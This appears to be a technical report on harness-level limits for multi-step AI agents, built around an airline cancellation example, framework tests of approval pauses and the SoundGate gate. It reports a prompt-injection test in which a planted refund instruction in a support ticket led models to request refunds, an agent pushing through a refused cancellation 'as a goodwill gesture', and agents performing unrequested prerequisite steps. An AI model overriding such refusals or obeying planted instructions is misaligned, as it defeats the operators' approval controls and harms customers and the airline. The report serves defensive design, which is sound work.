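# Checkpoints, staged permissions and fault states as limits on what AI agents do in multi-step tasks

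## What a multi-step agent does and what it means to limit it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to propose the next action. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and office administration, where one request can take many rounds of the loop. Some actions change things outside the conversation, and not all of those changes can be undone. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, cite cases in which agents emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases.

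Developers can try to train such mistakes out of the model. They can also build limits into the surrounding software that block a dangerous action until some condition holds, whatever the model proposes. Industrial plants have long used interlocks for much the same purpose. For agents, these limits include checkpoints, which an action must pass before it takes effect; staged permissions, which exist only during part of a task; and fault states, which are restricted modes the software enters when something has gone wrong.

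### The agent loop

A run begins with an instruction, such as a customer's message. An ordinary program, which developers usually call the harness, sends the model that instruction, the history of the run so far, and a list of tools (functions the model can call, such as one that looks up a booking). The model returns text. If the text is a tool call, meaning a function's name with values for its arguments, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the history, and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer instead of another call.

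Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) formalize this in *AgentSpec*. Let u be the user's instruction and s_i the agent's state after i steps. The model picks the action a_i = Δ(u, s_i), and the action produces an observation, which determines the next state, s_(i+1). The run is the chain s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on up to s_n. The part of that chain the harness can store is the trace, which is the ordered record of the tool calls, their arguments and their results.

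Nothing the model writes has an effect by itself. It can produce a request to cancel a booking, but code has to do the cancelling, and code can decline. The component that does the declining is a gate. It examines each proposed call before the call takes effect, and it allows the call, holds it until somebody approves, or refuses it. (Some harnesses accept several calls at once, which makes the gate's job harder.)

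Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, so the payment should go through, but the user may later have a colleague named Bob too. Their rule runs before any transfer and checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If he is not, the software asks the user. The check does not depend on what the model has concluded about Bob. When a gate refuses an action outright, the harness can return the refusal to the model as another result, and the model can then propose a different action.

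### An airline cancellation in seven steps

Suppose a customer asks an airline's support agent to cancel a reservation, refund the fare and send a confirmation. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers, includes a realistic airline policy for such requests. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent may not cancel and must transfer the customer to a human. Otherwise, the agent may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's travel insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

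The benchmark's tool list, which *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reprints, has a cancellation tool but no separate tool for the refund or the notice. An airline could just as well give each its own tool. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) already treats cancellation and refund as separate procedures, and if the notice is also separate, the task has seven steps.

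Three of them have effects that matter here. Each effect has a commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer undo the effect by itself.

| Step | What the agent needs from it | Commit point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the customer | A user ID | None; the call only reads |
| 2. Read the reservation | Flights, fare, cabin, booking time, insurance | None; the call only reads |
| 3. Check eligibility | No flown segment, and at least one valid ground | None; the calls only read |
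| 4. Obtain approval | The customer's explicit yes to the listed details | None in the booking or payment system |
| 5. Cancel | Confirmation of the new status | The booking system records the cancellation and releases the seats |
| 6. Refund | A reference number for the payment | The payment provider accepts the instruction |
| 7. Notify | Confirmation of sending | The message leaves the airline's mail server |

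The position of a commit point depends on how the tool is built. If the mail system holds outgoing messages for a minute, the last commit point comes a minute later, and the airline can stop the message until then. The refund commits at the start, days before the money arrives (the benchmark's policy allows five to seven business days). Once the refund has committed, the airline can charge the customer again, but this is compensation, a second transaction that balances the first without erasing it. Compensation works much better for some effects than for others.

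The harness also receives confirmation of an effect after the commit point, if at all. If the reply is lost, the harness is left with a call that may or may not have taken effect.

### Checkpoints, staged permissions and fault states

The obvious place for a checkpoint is just before step 5. It allows the cancellation call to run only if the trace contains a lookup of this reservation, a result showing that the customer has flown no part of it, one of the four grounds, and the customer's agreement to this particular cancellation.

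*τ²-Bench* has no such gate. The rules are in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, and the policy text includes a warning that the booking interface does not check them. If the model misreads a date, the cancellation goes through. The benchmark's predecessor, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), builds some restrictions into the tools, so that a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error. It leaves others to the model. For example, the model has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for, and the booking tool accepts whatever number it receives. The payment restriction is an enforced limit, while the baggage rule is an instruction that holds only as long as the model follows it.

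Instructions become even weaker in long tasks. Many harnesses compress the history when it grows too long, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, points out that compression tuned to keep task-relevant information can drop safety constraints that have not come up since the start. A gate's rules are stored outside the history, so compression cannot remove them. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into gates, attaches the airline's rule about flown segments to the cancellation tool, so the rule applies whenever the agent calls that tool, however long the task has run.

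A checkpoint, as used here, stops an action before it happens. Programmers often use the same word for a saved copy of a program's state, which lets a run resume from an earlier moment. "Snapshot" is a safer name for that. Restoring a snapshot from just before step 6 resets the agent's record of the run but does not reverse the refund, which has already gone out. The restored agent has no record of the payment and may well send it again.

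Staged permissions limit what the agent can attempt. During steps 1 to 4, it may only look things up and write to the customer. It gets permission to cancel when the customer agrees, and loses it when the booking system confirms the cancellation. Only then does it get permission to refund this amount for this reservation, and that permission ends when the payment provider confirms the refund. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2, it cannot pay anyone, because it does not yet have permission to.

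Suppose the refund call times out. The provider may have accepted the instruction or never received it. The agent could refund the customer twice if it tries again, or report a refund that does not exist if it goes on to step 7. The harness can enter a fault state, in which the agent may only look up the refund's status or hand the case to a human. The fault state lasts until the agent gets a definite answer or an authorised person clears it.

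A fault state is a mode of the software, and entering it does not guarantee that the world is in a safe state. In a safe state, harm does not grow if the agent does nothing more. In the timed-out run, the customer has lost the seat and may not have been refunded, and the price of a replacement ticket may be rising while the agent waits. Stopping early can also do harm. Before step 5 the reservation is still intact, but if the only valid ground for cancelling is that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the customer can lose the right to cancel if the agent halts in the twenty-third hour.

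### Why checking each call separately is not enough

The simplest gate checks each call separately, testing whether the tool is on a permitted list and whether the arguments fall within set bounds. Tiffany and colleagues explain why this fails when a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money, but a gate that permits only those two still lets the agent send any amount to any account. Bounds written in advance do not help much, because the correct recipient and amount appear only when the agent reads the transaction history. The gate has to store that result and compare the payment with it.

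The same weakness takes several forms in the airline task. The agent might send the refund before cancelling the booking. Both calls are permitted, but if the cancellation fails, the customer keeps both the money and the seat. The agent might also refund a $300 fare twice. If the gate caps each refund at $500, both payments are under the cap, but the customer receives $600 in total.

A gate that keeps a record of earlier steps can still miss a subtler failure. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforces the airline's confirmation rule by blocking any tool from changing a reservation unless the customer has said yes. However, the yes can come anywhere earlier in the conversation, and the rule does not tie it to a particular reservation. If a customer with two bookings agrees to cancel one, the rule also allows the agent to cancel the other. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A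 Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the general problem as actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework that checks whole traces against procedural rules, found that every model it tested was weakest at keeping steps in order across the run. The models chose the right branch of a procedure and filled in arguments correctly at much higher rates. They rarely made the wrong number of calls, but those errors did a lot of damage. In the tests of *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules at the level of the operating system, 18 of 38 rules involved more than one event, for example "run tests before commit". Filters at the tool-call boundary fell further behind on those rules because they stored nothing from one call to the next. Both results suggest that a filter without memory misses a large class of ordinary mistakes,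 though neither shows how often real deployments go wrong.

### How errors accumulate over a long task

An agent that rarely makes an error on any one step is still likely to make one somewhere in a long enough task. If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 2%, that chance is about 10% after 5 steps, 13% after the seven steps of the airline task, 33% after 20 and 87% after 100. Keeping it at 10% over 100 steps would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

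Agents are completing longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that the most capable agents can handle tasks of about a working week on the benchmark of METR, an evaluation organisation. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the length drops to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI when the standard is 80% success on the companies' real internal work.

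The formula is a simplification, mainly because errors are not independent. An agent that misreads the fare at step 2 will propose the wrong refund at step 6 because it stays consistent with its earlier reading. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, explains that flawed outputs go back into the history and later decisions build on them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls it self-conditioning when earlier errors lead to later ones. In its manual review of failed runs on three benchmarks of agent tasks, roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld looked like this. These figures are rough because judging whether a single step was correct is partly subjective.

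Self-conditioning affects only the steps after the first error, where it may lead to a series of others. If the error rate is 2% per step until then, the chance of a first error is still 10% after 5 steps and 33% after 20. The formula also treats all steps as equally difficult and all errors as equally bad. In practice, some steps are harder than others, and a refund sent by mistake is worse than a misread reservation because the agent can't take back the refund but can read the reservation again.

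*The Horizon Gap* calls independent error a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. It interprets the evidence as showing that long runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will derail. This is a reason to put checkpoints directly before commit points. A checkpoint before the refund can compare the amount with the fare in the booking system, even if no one knows at which step the agent went wrong.

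## What a mandatory checkpoint must guarantee

A checkpoint before a refund is no use if the refund can go out while approval is pending. Many developers build their harness on a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop. Frameworks usually include a function that pauses a run until a person approves an action, and ways to cancel a run or limit its time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these functions in six open-source frameworks and found that all six let through some effects that users would expect them to stop.

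The expectation comes largely from the vendors. LangChain, which makes the LangGraph framework, describes its interrupt function as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". In an OpenAI guide, a support agent tries to cancel an order, and "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". Neither sentence is a formal specification, so Khan lets the maintainers decide whether the failures are bugs. He calls them a mismatch between what the documentation leads operators to expect and what the software does.

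### The barrier contract

Khan writes the expectation down as a contract with four clauses, one for each way of stopping a run. A gated effect is one that the operator has put behind an approval. Applied to the airline's refund, the clauses work like this:

1. Approval: no gated effect of the run takes place between the pause and the decision. If the agent has asked a supervisor to approve a $300 refund, the money stays put until the supervisor answers, whether that takes five seconds or five hours.
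2. Rejection: a rejected effect never takes place. If the supervisor says no because the customer has already flown the first leg, the refund does not go out then, and it does not go out later because another part of the run tries it again.
3. Resumption: each logical effect takes place at most once. If the run refunds the fare, pauses over some other question and then resumes, the customer receives $300 and not $600.
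4. Cancellation and timeout: once the caller has seen that the run stopped, no further effect of the run lands. If the harness reports a timeout and an employee pays the customer by hand, the agent's own refund must not arrive a minute later.

All four clauses apply at the commit point. During a pause, the agent may calculate the refund and submit it to a gate. It breaks the contract only if the payment provider accepts the instruction. A test can therefore give a yes-or-no answer for each clause by checking when the effect happened and how many times.

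The contract only forbids things, so a gate that held every refund forever would satisfy all four clauses. Somebody has to make sure separately that decisions arrive. The contract also does not require the facts behind a request to still be true when the approval comes. A supervisor who answers a day late may approve a cancellation that the policy allowed only within 24 hours of booking. LangChain advises developers to recheck prices, stock and policies after a long pause. The fourth clause does not help with an effect that committed before the stop, so the harness still has to find out what happened to a refund call that timed out.

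### How an effect gets past a pause

Frameworks run independent pieces of work in parallel to save time. In LangGraph, a developer writes the agent as a graph whose nodes are functions. LangGraph runs all the nodes that are ready in parallel, in a step called a superstep, and starts the next superstep when they have finished. Suppose the airline's developer puts the supervisor's approval of the refund on one branch and the confirmation e-mail on another, because neither needs the other's output.

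1. LangGraph starts both nodes in the same superstep.
2. The approval node calls the interrupt function. This raises an exception, which stops that node and signals a pause.
3. The e-mail node does not receive the exception. It carries on and hands the message to the mail server, which sends it.
4. The superstep ends. LangGraph returns control to the harness, which shows the supervisor the request.
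5. The supervisor rejects the refund, but the customer already has an e-mail confirming it.

The refund itself can go through before approval in the same way if the developer puts the approval and the payment on separate branches. Answering faster does not help, because the question reaches the supervisor only after the superstep is over. Khan varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, and the effect occurred during the pause in all 20 repetitions at every length. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

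The other frameworks schedule work differently but have the same problem. LlamaIndex Workflows passes events between steps, Microsoft Agent Framework sends messages to several nodes at once, and the OpenAI Agents SDK can run several tool calls from one model turn. OpenAI's documentation for the JavaScript version of its SDK says that a call that needs approval does not run without it, and that the run pauses at the end of the turn. Other calls from the same turn can therefore run before anyone sees the approval request.

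To find out which effects are at risk, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows of three to eight nodes, each with one approval pause and one to three effects. All 577 effects that shared a superstep with the pause took place before the decision. None of the 331 effects on parallel branches in later supersteps did, because the pause keeps LangGraph from starting another superstep. None of the 363 effects after the approval on the same path did either.

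As the last figure suggests, a simple precaution is to place every consequential action downstream of its own approval. This works as long as the developer defines the whole graph, but when the model decides which tools to call together, the developer no longer controls what runs alongside the approval.

### How resuming repeats an effect

When a paused LangGraph node resumes, it restarts from its beginning, according to LangChain's documentation, so everything before the pause happens again. Suppose a node refunds the $300 fare and then asks the supervisor whether to add a voucher. The supervisor says yes an hour later. LangGraph restarts the node, which sends the refund a second time, then reaches the question, receives the supervisor's answer and continues. The customer now has $600 and a voucher, although the model made no mistake and the supervisor approved only the voucher.

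LangChain tells developers to put effects after the pause or in a separate node, or to make them idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. One developer objected on the company's forum, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, that splitting a node in two "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". LangChain says the JavaScript version of LangGraph follows the same rule. CloudWeGo's *Eino*, a framework that Khan did not test, does too.

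Splitting the node seems to work in normal operation. In the 1,000 random workflows, the node with the pause ran again every time, while effects that other nodes had completed ran only once. However, Khan reported a flaw in how LangGraph orders its writes when it saves a snapshot. If the program crashes at the wrong moment, one machine repeats the node and its effects, while another does not. Several other developers reproduced the repeated effect.

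Restarting is a design choice. Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK save the results of completed work and reuse them when they resume. LlamaIndex Workflows restores the progress of each step. All three passed Khan's test for repeated effects.

### Effects that land after a stop

Whether cancelling a run stops a tool depends on how the tool runs. In Python, a tool can run as asynchronous code, which the framework can stop at the points where the code waits for something. It can also run on a worker thread, which continues after the framework stops waiting for it. If the refund tool uses a thread and the harness cancels the run, the harness receives a "cancelled" status but the thread still sends the refund. Khan found that threaded tools kept running after cancellation in all five Python frameworks, while purely asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three where he tested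 them. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even asynchronous tools kept running, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise, its standard form of pending work.

Time limits fail in more varied ways. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program, but the tool's effect still occurred after that program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and taken effect, so the caller waited past the deadline and the limit prevented nothing. The OpenAI Agents SDK cannot interrupt a synchronous tool, so it raises an error if a developer tries to build an agent with a time limit on one. This seems the best of these behaviours because the developer learns of the problem before any customer encounters it.

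| Framework and release | Effect during an approval pause | Effect repeated on resumption | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
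| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval before the action | Not tested | Yes, on worker threads | No, but the effect lands before the late timeout report |

Khan obtained these results without a language model. He was testing what the framework does with a given plan, so a model would only have added randomness. For each failure, he wrote the smallest workflow that could show it, replaced real effects with log entries, and decided in advance what would count as a violation. The method is good at showing that a failure exists and how it happens, but it cannot show how often it happens.

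The results come from a single-author preprint, and the author also built the repair he recommends. He repeated every test in at least three environments and published the code for review. The findings apply to the releases in the table, some of which are already out of date. LangGraph has reached at least version 1.2.12, and LangChain still tells developers in its documentation that a resumed node starts again from the beginning. The documentation explains how to handle several branches that pause at once, but not what happens when one branch pauses and another keeps acting.

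Users have run into some of these failures. Khan found 13 public reports: six of repeated work, two of work that continued after a cancellation, and five of frameworks mishandling parallel pauses. None of those five describes an effect that occurred while somebody was deciding, possibly because operators never notice. The evidence for this failure therefore comes from Khan's experiments.

### How often agents run into the parallel leak

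In an agent that chooses its own tool calls, the leak can occur only when the model requests a consequential action and at least one other call in the same turn. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they combined a consequential action with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did so in 14% of the runs in which it called the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Most of these cases came from a few tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task but never in a transfer task, where Claude combined them in about a third of runs.

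Three other models almost never combined calls when he used them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. They did not combine harmless lookups either when he removed the dangerous tool, so their failure to combine calls was not evidence of caution. Through a different provider, Llama 3.3 70B combined a consequential action with a lookup in 8% of runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 2% of runs when he used it directly through Google, and a DeepSeek model never did through DeepSeek's own service.

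Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks that caused the most trouble, 300 runs per model. An effect landed during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. When he sent every effect in the same runs through his external gate, SoundGate, none landed.

The 215 leaks are weaker evidence than they look because the test graph always puts the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another, so a leak was certain once the model combined the calls. Khan acknowledges that this follows from the mechanism. The OpenAI SDK allows a harness to attach the approval to the refund call itself. If the model then combined a refund with two lookups, only the harmless lookups would run during the pause. A turn is dangerous when it contains two consequential actions and only one needs approval, which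 could easily be the case with the airline's refund and e-mail.

That kind of turn was uncommon on *τ-bench*, whose tasks Khan did not write. He recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on the benchmark's retail and airline tasks. The model requested a gated action in 71 of them, but never in the same turn as a harmless lookup. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. Of GPT-4o's 52 turns with a gated action, 9 contained two or more consequential actions, while none of Claude's did.

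But when Khan wrote tasks that explicitly ask for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both in one turn in all 500 runs. He concludes that whether the model combines calls depends on the task, not on any general tendency to avoid combining them. This fits the data, although he tried only one model on these tasks. It is also unclear how closely the airline task resembles them, because a confirmation e-mail should depend on whether the refund succeeded, and a careful model would wait for that result before writing it.

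Many tasks require more than one consequential action. In *τ-bench*, the reference solutions include at least two in 15 of 50 airline tasks and 45 of 115 retail tasks. The benchmark's own agent avoids taking several at once by keeping only the first tool call in each turn.

An attacker can also deliberately cause the dangerous turn. Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket and tested it 100 times on each of four models. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. Figures from ordinary customer requests would therefore underestimate the risk for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

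### Serialise, leak or use an admission point

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options, and that just two of them keep the first clause of the contract. The argument has two premises:

- Two or more branches of one scheduling step can run at the same time, and each commits its own effects. A scheduling step is a group of actions that the framework runs together, such as a superstep in LangGraph.
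- An approval pause suspends only its own branch, and the decision cannot arrive until control has left the step and returned to a caller who can deliver it.

Suppose one branch of a step pauses to ask about the refund while another is about to send an e-mail that should wait for the same decision. The e-mail can reach its commit point while the step is running (the first premise), but the decision cannot arrive in that time (the second). Unless something delays the e-mail, it can therefore go out before the decision is received.

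If nothing delays the e-mail, it goes out during the pause, which is a leak. If the step's own schedule delays it, every branch with an effect has to wait for the approval, and the framework has serialised them. The only other possibility is that a component outside the schedule, which Khan calls an admission point, holds the e-mail until the decision while the other branches continue.

The argument is valid, mostly because its cases cover every possibility: the e-mail waits or it does not, and whatever makes it wait is part of the schedule or is not. But it does not show that the gate must be external. Serialising is a good solution for an airline that does not mind a slower agent, and an admission point can be part of the framework as long as the parallel schedule does not control it. Khan accepts both points but prefers an external gate for practical reasons, since a company can install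 one itself, use it with several frameworks and keep it when a framework changes.

LangChain already offers a version of serialising in its approval add-on for agents, which is built on the interrupt function that Khan tested. By default, the add-on pauses after the model has answered and before any tool call of that turn runs. The pause holds back an e-mail requested together with a refund, but it also delays a harmless lookup requested in the same turn.

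The add-on also has a newer per-call mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents and plans to make the default. In this mode, each call on the developer's approval list waits separately, and all other calls run immediately. This comes close to an admission point inside the framework. But if the developer leaves the e-mail tool off the list, the e-mail goes out while the supervisor is still considering the refund.

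Two documented quirks of the add-on show how easily the other clauses can fail. First, a developer can supply a rule that decides which calls need review, and the add-on runs the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires review, the tool runs and the add-on ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection. For example, a rule might require review only for bookings less than 24 hours old. If the agent requests a refund 23 hours after the booking and the supervisor rejects it two hours later, the refund still goes out because the rule no longer applies. Second, in per-call mode, if a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers can run while their requests still appear pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time.

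A company could also move its agent to a durable-execution engine, which records every completed action so that a program can survive a crash. Khan ran the same tests on one such engine, Temporal, and it solved the problem of repeated effects. When he shut down the program doing the work and had a new one replay the entire history, the earlier effect still happened only once.

Temporal did not solve the other problems. An effect on a parallel branch went through while the workflow was waiting for approval. A cancelled task on a worker thread still completed its effect unless it had been sending heartbeats, the regular signals through which Temporal delivers a cancellation. A task that ran past its time limit also completed its effect. An airline that switched to Temporal would therefore still need something else to hold the refund. Temporal's documentation describes cancellation and timeouts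 this way and does not suggest that waiting on one branch pauses the others, so Khan does not claim that Temporal's behavior contradicts its documentation.

### How SoundGate works

SoundGate is a small program that runs separately from the framework. The developer puts a wrapper of about 20 lines of Python around each tool that has an effect. Before the tool acts, the wrapper submits the effect to SoundGate, and it lets the tool act only if the answer is "release". A submission contains the identity of the run, a key that names the effect, and a flag for whether the effect needs approval. Khan's algorithm then makes these checks in order:

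1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released an effect with this run and key, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it and record the release.

When the supervisor approves the refund, SoundGate records the release and the wrapper makes the payment. If LangGraph later restarts the node, the wrapper submits the refund again and the second check stops it. If the harness has cancelled the run and a leftover thread submits the refund, the first check prevents the thread from paying anyone, though it may keep computing.

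The fourth check tests only the effect's own flag, regardless of whether the run has paused over something else. If the airline marks the refund, but not the e-mail, as needing approval, SoundGate releases the e-mail at once, even while the supervisor is deciding about the refund. SoundGate therefore stops the parallel leak only for effects that the developer has flagged. The agent can continue lookups and other harmless work during a hold.

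The key determines which calls SoundGate treats as the same effect. If the developer names it after the action and the reservation, every attempt to refund that reservation counts as the same effect, so a second refund that the airline owes, for instance for a baggage fee, is refused as a duplicate. If the developer computes the key from the call's arguments, two refunds of $300 match, but refunds of $300 and $299 count as different effects and the supervisor has to consider both. Keys that the framework generates are risky because a framework may generate a new one when it repeats the call, and SoundGate would then treat the repetition as a new effect.

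If a payment is guaranteed to happen at most once, it may never happen. SoundGate records the release before the wrapper pays, so if the wrapper crashes in between, a retry looks like a duplicate and the customer gets nothing until somebody investigates. This is usually better than paying twice, but the harness needs a way to recover. SoundGate also cannot recall a refund once the payment provider has it. It can check each phase of a two-phase payment, such as an authorisation followed by a capture, but it will not undo the authorisation if a supervisor rejects the capture.

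Khan designed SoundGate so that a failure leads to inaction. If the wrapper cannot reach the gate, it must block the effect. An optional log on disk preserves the record of what the gate has released or cancelled when it restarts. A separate timer can reject requests that nobody has answered by a deadline. Each decision carries a cryptographic code, which prevents someone on the network from forging an approval.

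Khan used formal methods to check the core logic and tested whether the gate interferes with legitimate work. GPT-4o completed 20 *τ-bench* retail episodes with the gate and 20 without it. The gate immediately approved and released all 20 consequential actions that the agent requested, adding about a millisecond to each. The agent's score differed in eight of the 20 pairs, and in three of those it was higher with the gate. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models. That is plausible, since the gate refused nothing, but 20 episodes are too few to measure a small drop in the agent's score.

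### Complete mediation

SoundGate can stop only the effects submitted to it. Its guarantees therefore depend on complete mediation, the condition that every path to an effect passes through the gate. Khan places SoundGate in a line of security designs that goes back to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, and all of them depend on this condition.

The airline could create a way around the gate without noticing. A developer might add a tool for goodwill payments and forget the wrapper, or give the agent a command line that can contact the payment provider directly. Models also sometimes call tools that don't exist. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 117 of 1,000 runs, mostly on one difficult task. If a harness passes unknown tool names to a general-purpose handler, that handler is another way around the gate.

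The simplest way to achieve complete mediation is to carefully wrap every tool. Khan supplies a program that searches the code for direct calls to known tools, but it cannot detect calls inside third-party libraries or calls constructed at runtime. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its actions take effect unchecked and without any warning.

The operating system can enforce the condition more strictly. On Linux, a company can run the tools in a process that can connect only to the gate over the network. An unwrapped tool that tries to contact the payment provider then gets an error the first time anyone uses it. In Khan's tests, all five Python frameworks worked with SoundGate under this restriction. Network rules do not cover effects through shared files or memory, so he used other Linux restrictions to block those.

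These tests used no outside services, so they don't show how an approved refund would reach the payment provider. A process that can contact only the gate cannot send it there. The airline would need either another trusted component to make the payment or a way to open the connection after approval. A trusted component must accept refund requests only from the gate, because otherwise the agent could use it to bypass the gate.

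## Permissions that change from stage to stage

A gate that every effect passes through still needs rules for which effects to allow and when. SoundGate treats a refund the same way at every point in a run. If the airline flags refunds for approval, the supervisor gets a request even when nobody has cancelled the booking yet, and has to notice that the cancellation is missing. With staged permissions, whether an action is allowed depends on how far the task has progressed.

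### A stage table for the cancellation

A stage table lists the calls the agent may make in each stage, the evidence it needs to move on, and the permissions that lapse when it leaves. Here is one for cancelling a $300 reservation, R. It merges the first four steps of the task into one stage because they need the same permissions.

| Stage | Calls allowed | Evidence needed to leave | What lapses on leaving |
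|---|---|---|---|
| Look up and ask | Read the customer's profile and reservations; write to the customer | A record of R with no flown segment and a valid ground; the customer's yes to cancelling R | Access to the customer's other reservations |
| Cancel | Read R; cancel R, once | The booking system lists R as cancelled | Permission to cancel |
| Refund | Read R and its payment status; refund R, at most $300, once | A reference number from the payment provider | Permission to refund, used or not |
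| Notify | Send one message to the address on the profile | The mail server's confirmation | Everything that remains |

The harness decides whether the evidence is there. It asks the booking system for the status of R, and a statement from the model that the booking is cancelled does not count. (Some plants impose this kind of order with trapped keys, where finishing one step releases the key for the next.)

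The refund permission specifies one reservation, one maximum amount and one use. The agent therefore cannot refund the customer's other booking, pay more than the fare, or pay twice. The harness copies the reservation number and the fare from the booking record, so the model does not choose them. But if the agent mistakenly refunds only $200 of a $300 fare, it has used up the permission, and an employee has to refund the other $100. The airline could instead allow several refunds up to a total of $300, which would let the agent correct the mistake, but the gate would then have to keep a running total.

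### Showing the state or enforcing it

The airline could put the table in the prompt and update it after every call. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how much that kind of information helps an agent. Their agents worked through procurement projects of 5 to 18 steps, with a scripted user who asked for the steps out of order. Some steps depended on others, and partway through the user cancelled a step and changed the dependencies. The projects also included traps, such as a message that mentioned a finished step without ordering the agent to repeat it. An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every required step exactly once, repeated steps when explicitly ordered to, and did nothing else.

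The researchers kept the rules, the model and the episodes fixed and changed only how the state of the task reached the agent:

- Transcript: the agent sees the instructions and the conversation so far.
- Checklist: the harness adds an accurate list of every step's status to each message.
- Directive: the harness works out which step the user means and adds a line telling the agent what follows, for example that the step is already done.
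- Enforcement: the agent gets the same line, and a gate refuses any action that the state does not allow.

The success rates for ten-step projects, with 128 episodes per cell, were as follows. "Reasoning" means the model works through each turn before it answers.

| Condition | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25% | 38% | 80% |
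| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directive | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist was always accurate, but the models often ignored it. In one episode, Qwen3-235B wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then did it again. An unverified status list that the agent kept itself worked better than the accurate checklist (70% against 55%). Even then, nearly all the steps the agent wrongly repeated were marked done on its own list.

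The 98% score under enforcement mostly shows that the software kept a good record of the state, because a program that blindly attempted everything the user mentioned would score 100% behind a gate with a perfect record. For Qwen3-235B, enforcement's lead over directives depends on a scoring rule that counts a code quoted in a refusal as an action. Under the alternative rule the difference is not statistically significant, and with reasoning the two conditions do not differ reliably under either rule.

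DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, succeeded in all 32 of its episodes with only the transcript when it could reason and was instructed to perform each step once. A strong model with a cooperative user may not need a gate for this kind of bookkeeping.

Customers do not always cooperate. Zhang and colleagues also turned the airline policy of *τ²-Bench* into 16 rules and ran Qwen3-235B on the benchmark's tasks for 100 episodes per condition. This time, one middle condition attached policy facts to each record. The other used a notice that blocked a forbidden change once but let an identical second request through.

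| Condition | Tasks passed | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39% | 26 |
| Policy facts shown | 52% | 4 |
| Notice, then override | 49% | 8 |
| Enforcement | 54% | 0 |

The last three pass rates are too close to rank, but the override column is worrying. The agent repeated refused requests nine times, and eight of those changes went through even though they broke a rule. Six of these were cancellations that the policy did not allow. In one case the customer claimed that a colleague had promised the cancellation, and the agent went ahead "as a goodwill gesture". The gate made no measurable difference with Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted forbidden changes (73% without the gate, 75.5% with it).

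A version of the procurement test with real tools exposed a weakness that any stage table could have. When the user asked for a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites itself before taking the step. The gate allowed each call because the calls came in the right order. A stricter gate, which also refused steps that the user had not requested, eliminated these errors in 50 episodes. An airline agent could make the same error by cancelling a flight to unlock the payment when the customer asked only for a refund. The table above prevents this by requiring the customer's yes to cancelling R.

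### Spending a permission before the call runs

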